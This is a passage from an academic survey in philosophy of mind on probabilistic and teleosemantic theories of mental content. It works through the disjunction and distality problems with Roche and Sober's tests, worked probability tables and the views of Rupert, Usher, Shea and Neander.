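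Rupert could respond to the second horn by limiting the scope of his theory. Roche and Sober describe the theory as covering only concepts of natural kinds. If so, it allows that other states represent gates or birthdays and leaves them to another theory. But we would then have to know whether B represents a natural kind before we could apply the theory to it, and that is part of what we wanted a theory of content to determine.

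Artiga and Sebastián also discuss the philosopher Chris Eliasmith's proposal that a neural state cannot represent anything to which it is related by a computation inside the system. This would exclude earlier stages of visual processing. But many philosophers think that computations operate on representations, so we might have to know what represents what before we could identify the computations. The restriction also still allows a state to represent photons, and it rules out cases in which one brain state does represent another.

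### Causes

Roche and Sober's restriction to things that can cause the state excludes B itself and conditions about the future. It also excludes conditions that correlate with a state only because they share a cause with it, such as the barking next door for B or the open shops for the photoreceptors. Artiga and Sebastián note that Eliasmith requires a causal link partly to prevent one mental state from representing another that has the same cause.

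This restriction is more plausible for perception than for representation in general. Roche and Sober discuss only perceptual beliefs, which are about how things are now. But after a rat has learned that a tone precedes a shock, the tone seems to produce a state about the coming shock, which cannot be among that state's causes. A theorist could reply that earlier shocks helped create the connection, but a theory would then have to allow a state to represent a future event because of past events of the same type.

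Even for perception, many conditions remain when the candidates are restricted to causes. The broken latch, the open gate, the dog and the retinal pattern all cause B, so the restriction does not single out one link in the chain. A fox can also cause B, so whenever there is a dog or a fox, something in the garden can cause B. Roche and Sober therefore keep "dog or fox" as a candidate too.

The restriction could be stricter about what counts as a cause. Woodward's *Causation in biology* discusses proportionality, which concerns whether a description of a cause fits its effect without irrelevant detail. Lüchinger gives a standard example from Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet cloth. It is better to say that the pigeon pecked because the cloth was red than because the cloth was scarlet. In the garden, proportionality would exclude "dog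 and heads", because the coin is irrelevant. But if foxes triggered B as reliably as dogs do, "dog" would be like "scarlet", and "dog or fox" would be like "red". The requirement that excludes irrelevant conjunctions would then also make "dog or fox" a better candidate than "dog".

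## Taking the most-raised condition as the content

Instead of setting a threshold, a theorist can use a comparative rule, on which a state's content is whichever condition scores highest on some probabilistic measure, however low that score is. Sebastián and Artiga explain the appeal in *Information and Metacognition*. Once a theory gives up Dretske's demand for certainty, any lower cutoff seems arbitrary, and a comparative rule doesn't need one. The rule also selects at most one condition, which would end the indeterminacy, and it allows for error because the highest-scoring condition need not obtain every time the state occurs.

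### Three comparative rules

Rupert's rule, from *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (1999), is about terms in a "language of thought", the system of mental symbols in which some philosophers believe we think. Rupert gives each natural kind a *success rate* relative to each term. If horses have caused a person to use some mental term on 100 occasions, and the term "horse" on 45 of them, the success rate of horses relative to "horse" is 0.45. Under this rule, a term refers to the kind with the highest success rate relative to it.

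The success rate for horses is the proportion of the thoughts they cause that are "horse" thoughts. Rupert supposes that horses might cause only 5% of his own "horse" thoughts, because most come from conversation or from other thoughts. But when a horse makes him think of anything, he nearly always thinks of a horse, so the success rate is probably above 99%. A cow on a dark night may also cause a "horse" thought, but cows usually cause other thoughts, so their success rate is low and the "horse" thought is a mistake.

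The rule is narrower than these examples suggest. It covers only simple terms for natural kinds, and only when the thinker has no prior intentions that settle what the term refers to. Rupert thinks an infant's term for physical objects is more likely to meet these conditions than an adult's term for horses.

In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) begins by observing that causes are much more common than things represented. A dog causes someone's "dog" representation, but so do the photons that reach the retina and the dog's ancestors. As Artiga and Sebastián report his rule, a neural state refers to the set of causally related events that has the highest statistical dependence with it under all stimulus conditions. He considers both how probable the response is given the stimulus and how probable the stimulus is given the response. Eliasmith (2005) also considers how later neural processes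 decode the state.

The psychologist Marius Usher proposed the most explicit rule, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). A representation R has the content S if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. P(R|S) is greater than P(R|S′) for every other candidate stimulus S′.
2. P(S|R) is greater than P(S|R′) for every other representation R′.

Usher derives both conditions from pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio measure. P(R) cancels when we compare two stimuli for one representation, which leaves the first condition, and P(S) cancels when we compare two representations for one stimulus, which leaves the second. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate the second condition with a neural population that responds to all mammals. Dogs may trigger it, but it does not represent dogs if another population's response makes a dog more probable.

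Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, points out that this rule can handle frequent false alarms. Suppose a timid animal is in danger on 1% of occasions, and its alarm state occurs with probability 0.95 when there is danger and 0.2 when there is not. Fewer than 5% of its alarms then coincide with danger. The state can still represent danger, provided nothing else makes the state more probable than danger does and no other state makes danger more probable than this one does.

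### Roche and Sober's tests

Roche and Sober ask whether any theory of this type can solve both the disjunction and distality problems. They consider purely probabilistic causal theories, which determine a state's content from only a list of possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with the state. They do not assume that the correct theory is purely probabilistic. If all such theories fail, that would be a reason to add something else.

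The test for the disjunction problem uses two mutually exclusive conditions, X and Y, that do not exhaust the possibilities. B sometimes occurs with X and sometimes with Y. We assume that the content of B is X, Y or "X or Y". A theory handles the problem if, on at least one possible assignment of probabilities, it implies that the content is X and not Y or "X or Y".

The test for the distality problem uses a causal chain in which a distal cause leads to X, X leads to a proximal cause, and the proximal cause leads to B. Each link raises the probability of every later one and screens off the earlier links from the later ones. A theory passes if it selects X and neither of the other two causes on at least one assignment of probabilities. Roche and Sober call the challenge of passing both tests the "hard problem".

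They start with eight theories, which reduce to seven because probability raising is symmetric.

| B has the content X if and only if | Disjunction problem | Distality problem | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is certain given B | No | No | No |
| B is certain given X | Yes | No | No |
| B raises the probability of X (or X raises that of B) | Yes | No | No |
| Given B, X is more probable than any other condition | No | Yes | No |
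| B is more probable given X than given any other condition | Yes | No | No |
| B raises the probability of X by a larger difference than that of any other condition | Yes | No | No |
| X raises the probability of B by a larger difference than any other condition does | Yes | No | No |

The fifth theory resembles Rupert's rule and Usher's first condition. Roche and Sober do not list the ratio measure separately, because P(X|B) / P(X) equals P(B|X) / P(B), so the condition with the highest ratio is also the one that makes B most probable.

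The table lists the theory in the last row as a further alternative, but it is equivalent to the one in the fifth row. Both compare P(B|X) across conditions, and subtracting the same P(B) from every score does not change which condition scores highest. The table therefore contains only six different theories, though this does not affect the results.

The accepted manuscript also has a small wording problem, because a note defines a condition "distinct" from X as one that is logically independent of X. "Dog" entails "dog or fox", so the two are not logically independent, and under that definition the comparative theories would never compare them. The proofs do compare such conditions, so "distinct" has to mean only "different" for the results to hold.

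Roche and Sober then combine the seven theories into 240 hybrids. Half of these require X to meet the requirements of all the theories combined, and the other half require it to meet those of at least one. None passes both tests. Take the hybrids of the highest-posterior and largest-difference theories, for example. In a causal chain, X never has the largest difference, so a hybrid that requires both never selects it. A hybrid that accepts either one cannot exclude "X or Y", which always has a higher posterior than X. Treating the requirements as only necessary for content, or only sufficient, does not help either.

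The tests are easy to pass because a single assignment of probabilities is enough, however unrealistic. Roche and Sober therefore say that passing is a minor victory, while failing is fatal. The assignment they use for most of the passes on the disjunction problem shows how minor a pass can be. B raises the probability of X from 0.175 to 0.392, but lowers the probability of Y from 0.649 to 0.216 and of "X or Y" from 0.824 to 0.608. The theories based on a rise in probability select X because B counts against Y. B also occurs nearly every time that neither X nor Y obtains, which would be strange for a perceptual belief about either.

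### Disjunctions and ever narrower conditions

The garden example better shows what the measures do in ordinary cases, where B raises the probability of both the dog and the fox. To see the effect of narrowing a condition, suppose that a dog is near the observer on 4% of occasions and farther away on 6%. B occurs with probability 0.94 when the dog is near and 0.80 when it is far, so its overall probability given a dog is still 0.856.

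| Measure | Retinal pattern | Near dog | Dog | Dog or fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.933 | 0.291 | 0.662 | 0.811 |
| Ratio | 7.34 | 7.27 | 6.62 | 5.41 |
| Difference | 0.806 | 0.251 | 0.562 | 0.661 |
| Correlation with B | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The retinal pattern scores highest on every measure. If we exclude it, "dog or fox" scores highest on the posterior and the difference, "near dog" scores highest on the ratio, and "dog" scores highest only on the correlation.

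The posterior probability is higher for a disjunction than for either disjunct when B sometimes occurs with each. The difference between the posterior and the prior is also higher for the disjunction whenever B raises the probability of both disjuncts. The difference measure passes Roche and Sober's test only because B can lower the probability of Y.

A disjunction never has a higher ratio than the better of its disjuncts, because its ratio is an average of theirs. But the same reasoning counts against "dog" as the content. The probability of B given a dog is an average of its probabilities given a near dog and given a far one, so one of these must be at least as high. Whenever we can divide a condition into parts that affect the probability of B differently, at least one part has a higher ratio than the whole. A near dog in good light might have a higher ratio than a near dog in general,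 and one that is also facing the observer might have a higher ratio still. We can keep finding narrower conditions with higher ratios until further divisions make no difference to the probability of B.

Rupert considers a version of this objection. Some tigers are more typical than others and presumably cause "tiger" thoughts more efficiently, so his rule seems to imply that "tiger" refers only to stereotypical tigers. He first replies that stereotypical tigers do not form a natural kind. Even if they did, "tiger" could still refer to every tiger, because his rule has a clause for near-ties. Under that clause, a term refers to two or more kinds if they have roughly equal success rates, no other kind has a much higher one, and there is a large gap below them. If both replies fail, he suggests, it is not clear that good psychological explanations require the term to cover all tigers.

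Some natural kinds contain other natural kinds, but Rupert's rule handles these cases well when the term is specific. Mammals cause many thoughts other than "tiger", so their success rate relative to "tiger" is low, and the term refers to tigers. In the garden example, the same reasoning favours dogs over canids, whereas the restriction to natural kinds alone would allow either.

The rule has more trouble with a general term such as "mammal". The success rate of mammals is an average of the rates for individual species, so at least one species must have a rate as high as that of mammals in general. If cows caused "mammal" thoughts slightly more efficiently than other species did, the rule could select mammals only with its near-tie clause, and only if the species' success rates were close enough.

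Rupert's discussion of chimpanzees also makes the slide harder to block. A male chimpanzee might have a simple term for females with oestrus swelling, which do not seem to be a natural kind. Rupert suggests that the overlap of two or more natural kinds could itself count as a natural kind, at least when biology gives us a reason to treat it as one. But he is uncomfortable with this suggestion, because someone could construct counterexamples by finding an overlap with a very high success rate.

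Correlation does better than the other measures because it takes account of both kinds of failure, B without the condition and the condition without B. Fodor argued that a state correlates better with a disjunction of its causes than with either cause alone. Roche and Sober reply that this holds if "correlation" means a high conditional probability, but not in the statistical sense. In the garden, for example, B has a correlation of 0.722 with "dog" and 0.713 with "dog or fox". But the advantage is slight, and it would reverse if foxes produced the retinal pattern 50% of the time when they were there, instead of 40%. The correlation would then be 0.71 with "dog" and 0.74 with "dog or fox".

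### Why the nearest cause wins

The posterior can be higher for the dog than for the retinal pattern, but the ratio, the difference and the correlation cannot, because the proximal cause screens off the distal one.

Let C be the proximal cause and X the distal one. Because C screens off X from B, the following equation holds:

P(B|X) = P(C|X) × P(B|C) + P(not-C|X) × P(B|not-C)

The probability of B given X is therefore a weighted average of its probabilities with and without C. C raises the probability of B, so P(B|C) is the higher of the two, and P(B|X) is lower than P(B|C) unless X guarantees C. In the garden, the probability of B is 0.856 given a dog and 0.95 given the pattern. The pattern also has the higher ratio, because both probabilities are divided by the same P(B).

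For the difference, we can use an equation from the proof of Shogenji's formula:

P(X|B) − P(X) = [P(C|B) − P(C)] × [P(X|C) − P(X|not-C)]

The first bracket is the difference for C. The second is one probability minus another, so it cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if X and C always occur together. With the dog as X and the pattern as C, it is about 0.70, so the difference for the dog is about 70% of the difference for the pattern.

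Correlations along such a chain multiply, so B's correlation is 0.93 with the pattern but only 0.93 × 0.77, or 0.72, with the dog. The product of two positive numbers below 1 is lower than either.

Switching to another standard measure of support is unlikely to help. Roche and Sober show that picking the condition with the largest rise will favour the proximal cause on any measure that meets a weak requirement. The requirement is that evidence supports one hypothesis more than another if the evidence is more probable when the first is true than when the second is true, and less probable when the first is false than when the second is false. B meets both conditions in the garden, since it is more probable with the pattern than with a dog, and less probable without the pattern (0.01) than without a dog (0.049).

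Mutual information also cannot rise as we move back along a causal chain, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Once we know C, learning X adds no information about B, so the mutual information between B and the pair of C and X equals that between B and C alone. The pair's mutual information with B must also be at least as great as that of X alone, because adding C cannot reduce what we learn about B. Both results depend on C screening off X from B, although the inequality concerns averages over all the values of the variables and the ratio concerns one value of each.

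Roche and Sober use the inequality to test a two-step rule. The first step selects the set of alternatives that has the most mutual information with whether B occurs. The second selects the alternative in that set with the highest ratio. This rule can handle the disjunction problem. In the garden, B has 0.29 bits of mutual information with "dog, fox or neither" and 0.26 bits with "some animal or neither", so the rule selects the first set and then "dog". But B has 0.45 bits with whether the retinal pattern is present and only 0.24 with whether a dog is present. The inequality implies that the proximal cause can never have less mutual information with B than the distal cause has. Dividing dogs into near and far would also increase the mutual information, so the rule would then tend toward "near dog".

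### Faces and moving objects

Artiga and Sebastián had already raised the problem of proximal causes with an example from neuroscience. Researchers usually think that the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds selectively to faces, represents faces. But a face affects this area through earlier stages of visual processing, including neurons in the thalamus. Activity in the fusiform face area will normally depend more strongly on those neurons than on the face, so a comparative rule seems to imply that the area represents neural activity elsewhere in the brain. Even if a theory excluded other brain states as contents, the content would probably be "face-looking thing" rather than "face".

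A defender could insist that a state representing faces must depend more on faces than on anything else. Artiga and Sebastián doubt this, because we identify faces by detecting things that look like faces. Roche and Sober point out that Artiga and Sebastián only assert that the state will normally depend more on the nearer cause than on the face, whereas the proofs establish this for any nearer cause that screens off the face.

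The screening-off requirement matters in a related example from Sebastián and Artiga, in which someone looks at a moving red object. Separate brain systems process the object's colour and motion, and their outputs lead to a state that combines the two. They argue that this combined state depends at least as much on the motion state as on the object, so Usher's rule cannot explain why it represents the object and not the motion state.

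As described, the example does not quite work. The motion state also occurs when blue objects move, and then the combined state for red and motion normally does not follow. The combined state may therefore be much more probable given a moving red object than given the motion state. However, the colour and motion states *together* could screen off the object from the combined state. If they do, the proof applies to the pair, and the combined state will be more probable given the pair than given the object.

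Their larger point is that some mental states do represent other mental states, as when we are aware of what we are thinking. A theory therefore has to distinguish representing another state from merely being caused by it, which makes it hard to solve the problem by excluding internal causes. The proofs also show that Eliasmith's exclusion of internally computed relations would achieve little, because once we remove the nearest causes, the rule selects the nearest one that remains, such as the light reaching the retina.

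### How the two problems interlock

The highest posterior is the only measure in Roche and Sober's table that can select the middle link of a chain. In the probability assignment they use to show this, the posterior is 0.676 for the middle link, X, 0.637 for the distal cause and 0.632 for the proximal cause. X has a higher posterior than the proximal cause because the proximal cause never occurs without X, but X often occurs without the proximal cause, and B sometimes occurs in those cases.

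A referee suggested to Roche and Sober that something similar could happen naturally, because a dog produces different retinal patterns on different occasions. Suppose that the pattern in the garden comes in ten variants, all equally likely whatever produces it. Each variant has a posterior of only 0.093, so "dog", at 0.662, has a higher posterior than any of them. But the disjunction of the variants is the original pattern, which has a posterior of 0.933. Roche and Sober note that "dog" may have a lower posterior than this disjunction, and that choosing the condition with the highest posterior does not solve the disjunction problem anyway.

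Whether a condition counts as a disjunction depends on how we describe it, so excluding disjunctions does not by itself solve both problems. Excluding them would let "dog" beat every variant of the pattern and would rule out "dog or fox" as a candidate. But we could also treat the ten variants as a single pattern and "dog" as a disjunction of breeds. If there were twenty breeds, equally common and equally likely to cause B, each would have a posterior of 0.033 and would lose to every variant of the pattern. A theorist would need a reason other than the probabilities to combine the breeds but not the variants.

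The two problems also call for conflicting criteria. B responds more reliably to the proximal cause, the retinal pattern, than to the dog, so a theory that selects the dog must give something else more weight than reliability, most obviously the dog's higher posterior. But "dog or fox" has a higher posterior than "dog", and B responds to it less reliably. To select the dog in both cases, the theory must therefore rank it above the retinal pattern by posterior and above "dog or fox" by reliability.

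Passing both of Roche and Sober's tests is difficult but possible. They find one measure that does, the square of the posterior minus the square of the prior. It equals the ordinary difference multiplied by the sum of the posterior and the prior, so it gives extra weight to conditions that are already common. In the chain where X has the highest posterior, the probability of the proximal cause rises from 0.151 to 0.632 and that of X rises from 0.252 to 0.676. The ordinary difference is larger for the proximal cause, but the difference of squares is larger for X, at 0.393 against 0.377.

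Roche and Sober do not think this measure is plausible. They ask why we should square the probabilities rather than raising them to the third or fourth power. They also show that it fails a stronger version of the disjunction test, in which X and Y must both raise the probability of B. The score for "X or Y" is then the sum of the scores for X and Y plus a further positive amount, so the disjunction always scores higher than either. The ordinary difference also fails this stronger test.

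Other formulas can pass even the stronger test. One multiplies P(X|B) by P(B|X) and selects the condition with the highest product. If foxes in the garden produced the retinal pattern only 20% of the time, they would still raise the probability of B, but "dog" would score 0.611 and "dog or fox" only 0.507.

The product can also be higher for the dog than for the retinal pattern. Suppose that there is a dog on 20% of occasions, that it produces the pattern half the time, and that nothing else does. If B occurs with probability 0.9 when the pattern is present and 0.6 when it is absent, the product is 0.179 for the dog and 0.129 for the pattern. But a perceptual state that occurs 60% of the time when the retinal pattern is absent would be nearly useless. With the original figures for the garden, the product is 0.886 for the retinal pattern and 0.566 for the dog. So a rule that passes the tests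 may still give the wrong answer in the cases the theory was meant to explain.

### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián also describe cases where the comparison itself seems to be the wrong kind of test. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, so predators avoid it. Suppose that bees and droneflies each cause a certain state in a predator with probability 0.6, and that 40% of the insects the predator meets are bees and 60% are droneflies. Most occurrences of the state then coincide with droneflies. Yet the state seems to represent bees, or something like danger, because it would otherwise be hard to explain why the predator avoids harmless food.

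The state fails Usher's first condition for representing bees because bees and droneflies are equally likely to trigger it, each with a probability of 0.6. The condition compares only the probabilities of the state given each insect, so the state would fail it even if bees outnumbered droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián instead blame the theory's dependence on how common the insects are, and say it would be as if killing some bees could change what a frog's state represents. Usher's example of danger shows that most occurrences of a state can be errors. But under his rule, a creature cannot be mistaken about something that triggers its state just as readily as the real thing does.

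Artiga and Sebastián suggest that the rule's problem could get worse. As mimics become more common, bees may evolve to look less like the typical bee. The state would then be more probable given a dronefly than given a bee, so under the rule its content would be "dronefly".

One reply is to accept this result. Rupert discusses an imaginary species whose females respond more readily to males of another species than to their own, though mating with the wrong males does them little harm. He says it is unclear what their state should represent. That may be right when mistakes have no important consequences, but the predator's behaviour makes sense only because bees can sting. Another is that the predator represents "bee-looking thing", which covers both insects. This might be acceptable for a simple animal, but people can think about bees even if they usually mistake droneflies for them.

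### Contents with several causes and several vehicles

A comparative rule can also select too little. The human eye has three types of cone cell for colour vision, and different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same response in them. Artiga and Sebastián consider two such surface colours, called metamers, that lead to the same neural state. Intuitively, the state represents either colour. But if the state is even slightly more probable given one of them, under Usher's rule it represents only that one, however common the other is.

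Usher's second condition creates a similar problem when several states represent the same thing. Suppose one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both represent the path of a moving object. Some psychologists think such redundancy helps infants perceive the path as continuous when the object passes behind a screen. But if one network makes the path more probable than the other does, the condition prevents the other from representing it. If they make it equally probable, neither represents it, because the condition requires a strictly higher probability.

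Rupert's clause for near-ties could resolve the metamer case. If the two colours make the state about equally probable and nothing else makes it nearly as probable, the state represents both. He allows disjunctive reference when it is appropriate, as with "jade", which applies to two different minerals. A similar clause for representations would allow both networks to represent the path.

Artiga and Sebastián object that some ambiguous or redundant representations do not have nearly equal probabilities. More importantly, the clause gives the wrong result for the bees and droneflies. Both insects make the predator's state equally probable, so the clause implies that the state represents "bee or dronefly" and is correct when a dronefly causes it. The metamers and the insects can have the same probabilities, so a rule that depends only on the probabilities cannot treat them differently, even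 though the metamers seem to require a disjunctive content and the dronefly seems to cause an error.

The clause could also combine the links of a causal chain. In the garden, the probability of B is 0.95 given the retinal pattern and 0.94 given a near dog. If both were eligible, they would nearly tie, and the content of B would include a state of the retina.

### Whether a better measure might still work

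Roche and Sober think that purely probabilistic theories are still worth pursuing. They compare them with adaptationism, the research programme in biology that explains the traits of organisms by natural selection. It would be absurd to reject that programme because it has not yet solved some problem, and they think philosophers should be just as persistent. They add that they built their theories with only a few formal tools and that others are worth exploring.

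The comparison is fair insofar as nobody has shown that every possible measure must fail. But the failures in the table are more than unsolved problems, because the proofs apply to whole families of measures. The proofs depend on screening off, which we should expect wherever a distal object affects a state only through nearer causes. The measures that escape the proofs do so by giving extra weight to a high posterior. That weight would need an independent justification, and the measures would have to select the right condition with realistic probabilities.

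A later paper, *Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass 2020), presents a causal theory of content based on information theory as a solution to the problems of misrepresentation and disjunction. Information theorists usually measure the surprise of an event by the negative logarithm of its probability. On that measure, X reduces the surprise of B by the logarithm of P(B|X) / P(B), which is the pointwise mutual information again. A rule that compared only these reductions could select "dog" over "dog or fox", but it would still select the retinal pattern over the dog. To solve the distality problem as well, the rule would need a different comparison or something besides the probabilities.

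Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, defend the simpler theory that a belief's content is whatever the belief positively correlates with. They say this theory obviously allows misrepresentation, since a positive correlation need not be perfect. They also identify circumstances in which natural selection would lead organisms to form a belief with the content X instead of one with the content "X or Y". This could explain why an organism has one belief and not the other, but the simple theory still gives B several contents in the garden, because B positively correlates with "dog", "fox" and "dog or fox".

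## Letting function or use choose among the raised conditions

Natural selection might help determine what a belief is about, as well as explain why an organism has that belief and not another. On this proposal, the candidates for a state's content are the conditions whose probability it raises, and how the creature has used the state determines which of them is its content, so the probabilities don't have to single out one condition by themselves.

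Theories of this kind belong to *teleosemantics*, a family of views on which a representation's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents generally take something's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but we have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped, so pumping is the function. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. Proponents aim to explain false representations in a similar way.

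### Shea's two theories

In Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics, a state's content is roughly the condition that explains how the behaviour the state causes led to survival and reproduction. Shea's *Consumers need information*, which also contains his definition of correlational information, argues that such theories leave something out. We often explain a creature's success by saying that it acted on a true representation. But if "true" only means that the condition for success obtained, this explanation is close to circular.

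Shea therefore adds a requirement about information. Roughly, a state R has the content C if it meets three conditions:

1. R carries the correlational information that C obtains.
2. C is the condition that made the behaviour prompted by R successful during the system's evolution.
3. The evolutionary explanation of why the system exists today includes the fact that R carried this information.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) extends the theory from evolution to learning and limits it to states simpler than beliefs and conscious experiences. He replaces evolutionary functions with *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, over a range of inputs and circumstances, and that some process has stabilized. The process can be evolution, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's persistence.

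Shea draws the candidates from *exploitable correlational information*, which extends the correlational information of his earlier theory to cases where R lowers the probability of C. He admits that this definition is extremely liberal. To narrow the candidates, he defines *unmediated explanatory information* as the exploitable correlational information that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions by carrying out an algorithm. A correlation with C plays a mediated role if the explanation works only when we add that C correlates with some further condition. R represents C if R carries unmediated explanatory information about C.

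In *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies*, a response to reviewers of the book, Shea applies the definition to a rat that has learned an efficient route to food. When the rat sets off, a cell in its hippocampus is active. This activity correlates with the rat's being at a certain location, with a black dot on the floor there, and with the angles between the landmarks it can see. The direction the rat took led to food because of where it was. The dot and the angles help explain this success only if we add that they make the location likely, so the cell represents the location.

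### Why B represents a dog

Suppose a rabbit in the garden has state B, with the same probabilities as before, and hides whenever B occurs. Each time it hides, it loses 1 unit of energy from missed feeding. If there is a dog and the rabbit is in the open, it loses 5 units. The fox is always on the far side of a river it cannot cross, so the rabbit gains nothing by hiding from it.

Over 1,000 occasions, B occurs about 129 times: 86 times with a dog, 19 with a fox and 24 with neither. Hiding on those occasions saves the rabbit 428 units and uses up 129, so it ends up 299 units better off than a rabbit that never hides. A rabbit that always hid would save 500 units and use up 1,000. Natural selection therefore favours hiding when B occurs.

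On Shea's theory, B's content depends on which of its correlations explain this advantage. B raised the probability of a dog, and hiding saved energy when there was a dog, which is a complete explanation. B also raised the probability of the retinal pattern, but this explains the advantage only if we add that the pattern makes a dog more likely. The correlation with the pattern therefore has a mediated role, even though B raises the pattern's probability more than the dog's. Because content on this theory doesn't depend on which probability rises most, the proofs that favour the nearest cause do not apply.

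The open gate, like the pattern, is excluded because it mattered only by making a dog more likely. "Dog and heads" is excluded too, because a coin landing heads made no difference to the rabbit's safety. B also raised the probability of a fox, but this doesn't help explain why the habit spread, because hiding from foxes only wasted energy. "Dog or fox" helps explain it only through its first disjunct. Shea adds that disjunctions are usually poor candidates, because there is rarely a single reason why a state raises the probability of an arbitrary disjunction.

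B therefore represents a dog. It is false when a fox causes it or when there is no animal, so about 34% of its occurrences are errors. These errors need not involve any fault inside the rabbit, since Shea allows that a creature in an unfavorable environment can misrepresent its surroundings even when all its internal processes work as they should.

He also offers a fallible test for finding unmediated explanatory information. We look for the correlation with a natural property or object that would most improve the system's performance if strengthened and most harm it if weakened. The next table applies the first half of the test by supposing that B tracked various conditions perfectly over 1,000 occasions.

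| What B tracks perfectly | Times the rabbit hides | Times it hides from a dog | Energy gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original B) | 129 | 86 | 299 |
| Retinal pattern | 127 | 90 | 323 |
| Dog or fox | 150 | 100 | 350 |
| Dog | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Fox | 50 | 0 | −50 |

The rabbit does best if B tracks dogs, but only if we count what the rabbit loses through false alarms. If success just meant being hidden whenever there is a dog, tracking "dog or fox" would do as well as tracking "dog".

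Function also separates two cases that no rule based only on probabilities could. In the first, a predator's state responds equally to bees and droneflies. Avoiding bees protected the predator from stings, while avoiding droneflies only made it miss food, so the state represents bees however common droneflies become. In the second, a visual state responds about equally to two surface colours. If both colours belonged to ripe fruit, responding to either would have been useful, so the state could represent both.

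A state like B usually depends on earlier internal states, and Shea's theory assigns contents to those states too. In one of his cases, an animal learns to reach for a moving object. One internal state correlates with the colour of surfaces, another with local motion, and a third, which the first two produce, with the direction of the whole object's motion. Only the object's direction explains why reaching succeeded. Local colour and motion explain how the third state came to correlate with that direction, so the first two states represent local colour and motion. The explanation has to cover the whole process, which makes it harder for an arbitrary set of correlations to qualify.

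### Neander on responding to causes

On Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on how a creature uses it, whereas on Karen Neander's it depends on how the state is produced. Neander relies on *response functions*, which are functions to do something in response to something else. For example, many animals have a mechanism whose function is to produce melatonin, which makes them sleepy, in response to dimming light.

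Neander's definition covers only sensory and perceptual representations. According to the version in Martínez's review of her 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*, a representation R has the content "there's C" if and only if the sensory system has the function of producing R in response to C, in virtue of its being C. This definition alone does not settle how distal the content is. The rabbit's visual system has the function of producing B in response to dogs, but it does this by responding to retinal patterns, so it has the function of responding to those too.

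Neander therefore adds a *distality principle*. If a state has the function of responding to C by responding to Q, but not the function of responding to Q by responding to C, then its content is C, not Q. The rabbit's visual system responds to dogs by responding to retinal patterns, but not the reverse, so the principle excludes the retinal pattern as the content.

In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson describes the principle in terms of information, with the nearer cause carrying information about the farther one but not the reverse. This asymmetry would disappear on a probability-raising account, because probability raising is symmetric. Neander can appeal to the asymmetry because, on her view, one event carries information about another if the second causes the first. Her solution therefore gives up the probability-raising account instead of supplementing it.

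Neander's definition also limits what a state can represent. Shea describes a creature with a state that occurs when a patch of light appears on the ground, shortly before prey is likely to land there. On his theory, the state can represent the prey even though the prey does not cause it, which Neander's definition rules out.

A further difficulty is that the distality principle can select hidden features, whereas Neander wants perceptual states to represent visible ones. Garson reports a counterexample from Peter Schulte in which an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads evolve to catch only red insects because they need potassium. The toad's visual system then has the function of responding to potassium by responding to redness, so the principle selects potassium.

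Schulte's own solution relies on *constancy mechanisms*, which produce the same state from very different sensory inputs. For example, we see a tennis ball as roughly the same size even as its image on the retina grows and shrinks. So no single retinal pattern is the state's normal cause. The disjunction of all those patterns is still a candidate, so Schulte adds that the content must be the least disjunctive normal cause, and the most immediate one if several remain. Garson thinks the ban on disjunctions is right but ad hoc.

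He prefers a solution that Dretske proposed in 1986. Suppose that a kangaroo rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight or sound and can learn new signs of them, such as a smell. The list of sensory inputs that might trigger its snake state is open-ended, so the mechanism can't have the function of detecting a fixed disjunction of them. The inputs have the snake in common. This solution works well for animals that can learn new signs, but Dretske conceded that there is no principled answer for an organism with only one way of detecting something.

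A paper for a 2023 seminar at the University of Oslo defends informational teleosemantics, the family of theories that includes Neander's, with a solution based on counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened in other circumstances). The rabbit example shows how such a solution might work. If the retinal pattern had occurred without dogs, selection would not have favoured producing B in response to it, because hiding would have been useless. If dogs had produced a different pattern, selection would probably have favoured responding to that one instead. On this test, what matters is that the rabbit responds to dogs, whichever pattern they produce.

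It matters that these counterfactuals concern selection. If we asked only what would trigger B now, the test would pick out the pattern rather than the dog, because B would still occur with probability 0.95 if the pattern appeared without a dog. But asking what selection would have favoured makes the benefits of the behaviour relevant again. In the potassium case, the test would then pick out potassium, because selection would not have favoured catching red insects if they had contained none. A counterfactual test of this form would therefore solve the distality problem but conflict with Neander's preference for visible features.

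### Flies and small dark moving things

Critics of teleosemantics often argue that functions are as indeterminate as information. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. Catching flies helped its ancestors survive, but so did snapping at small dark moving things, since these were usually flies. The history of selection seems to fit "fly", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing" equally well.

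Shea replies that these conditions played different causal roles. A fly's being black did not keep any frog alive. He compares this to weighing an object, where volume may correlate with mass but only mass tips the scales. If we explain the frogs' survival by mentioning small dark things, we have to add that those things were usually flies, so their being small and dark played an indirect role.

Neander gives the opposite answer. The frog's visual system responds to an insect because it is small, dark and moving, not because it is a fly or food, so the state represents something small, dark and moving. She also argues that when a frog snaps at a dark speck that isn't a fly, nothing in its detection mechanism has malfunctioned, so its visual state is not in error. Likewise, if a distant fox has the visible features to which the rabbit's visual system responds, B correctly represents something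 with those features, and the fox no longer causes an error.

Martínez doubts that the causal facts support Neander's choice. Causal claims depend on context, and the neuroscientists who first studied these cells in the frog described them as detecting bugs. If we go instead by what a cell can strictly discriminate, the data-processing inequality implies that the cell carries at least as much information about the light reaching the eye as about the insect's visible features. Neander would then struggle to justify choosing the insect's features over the light.

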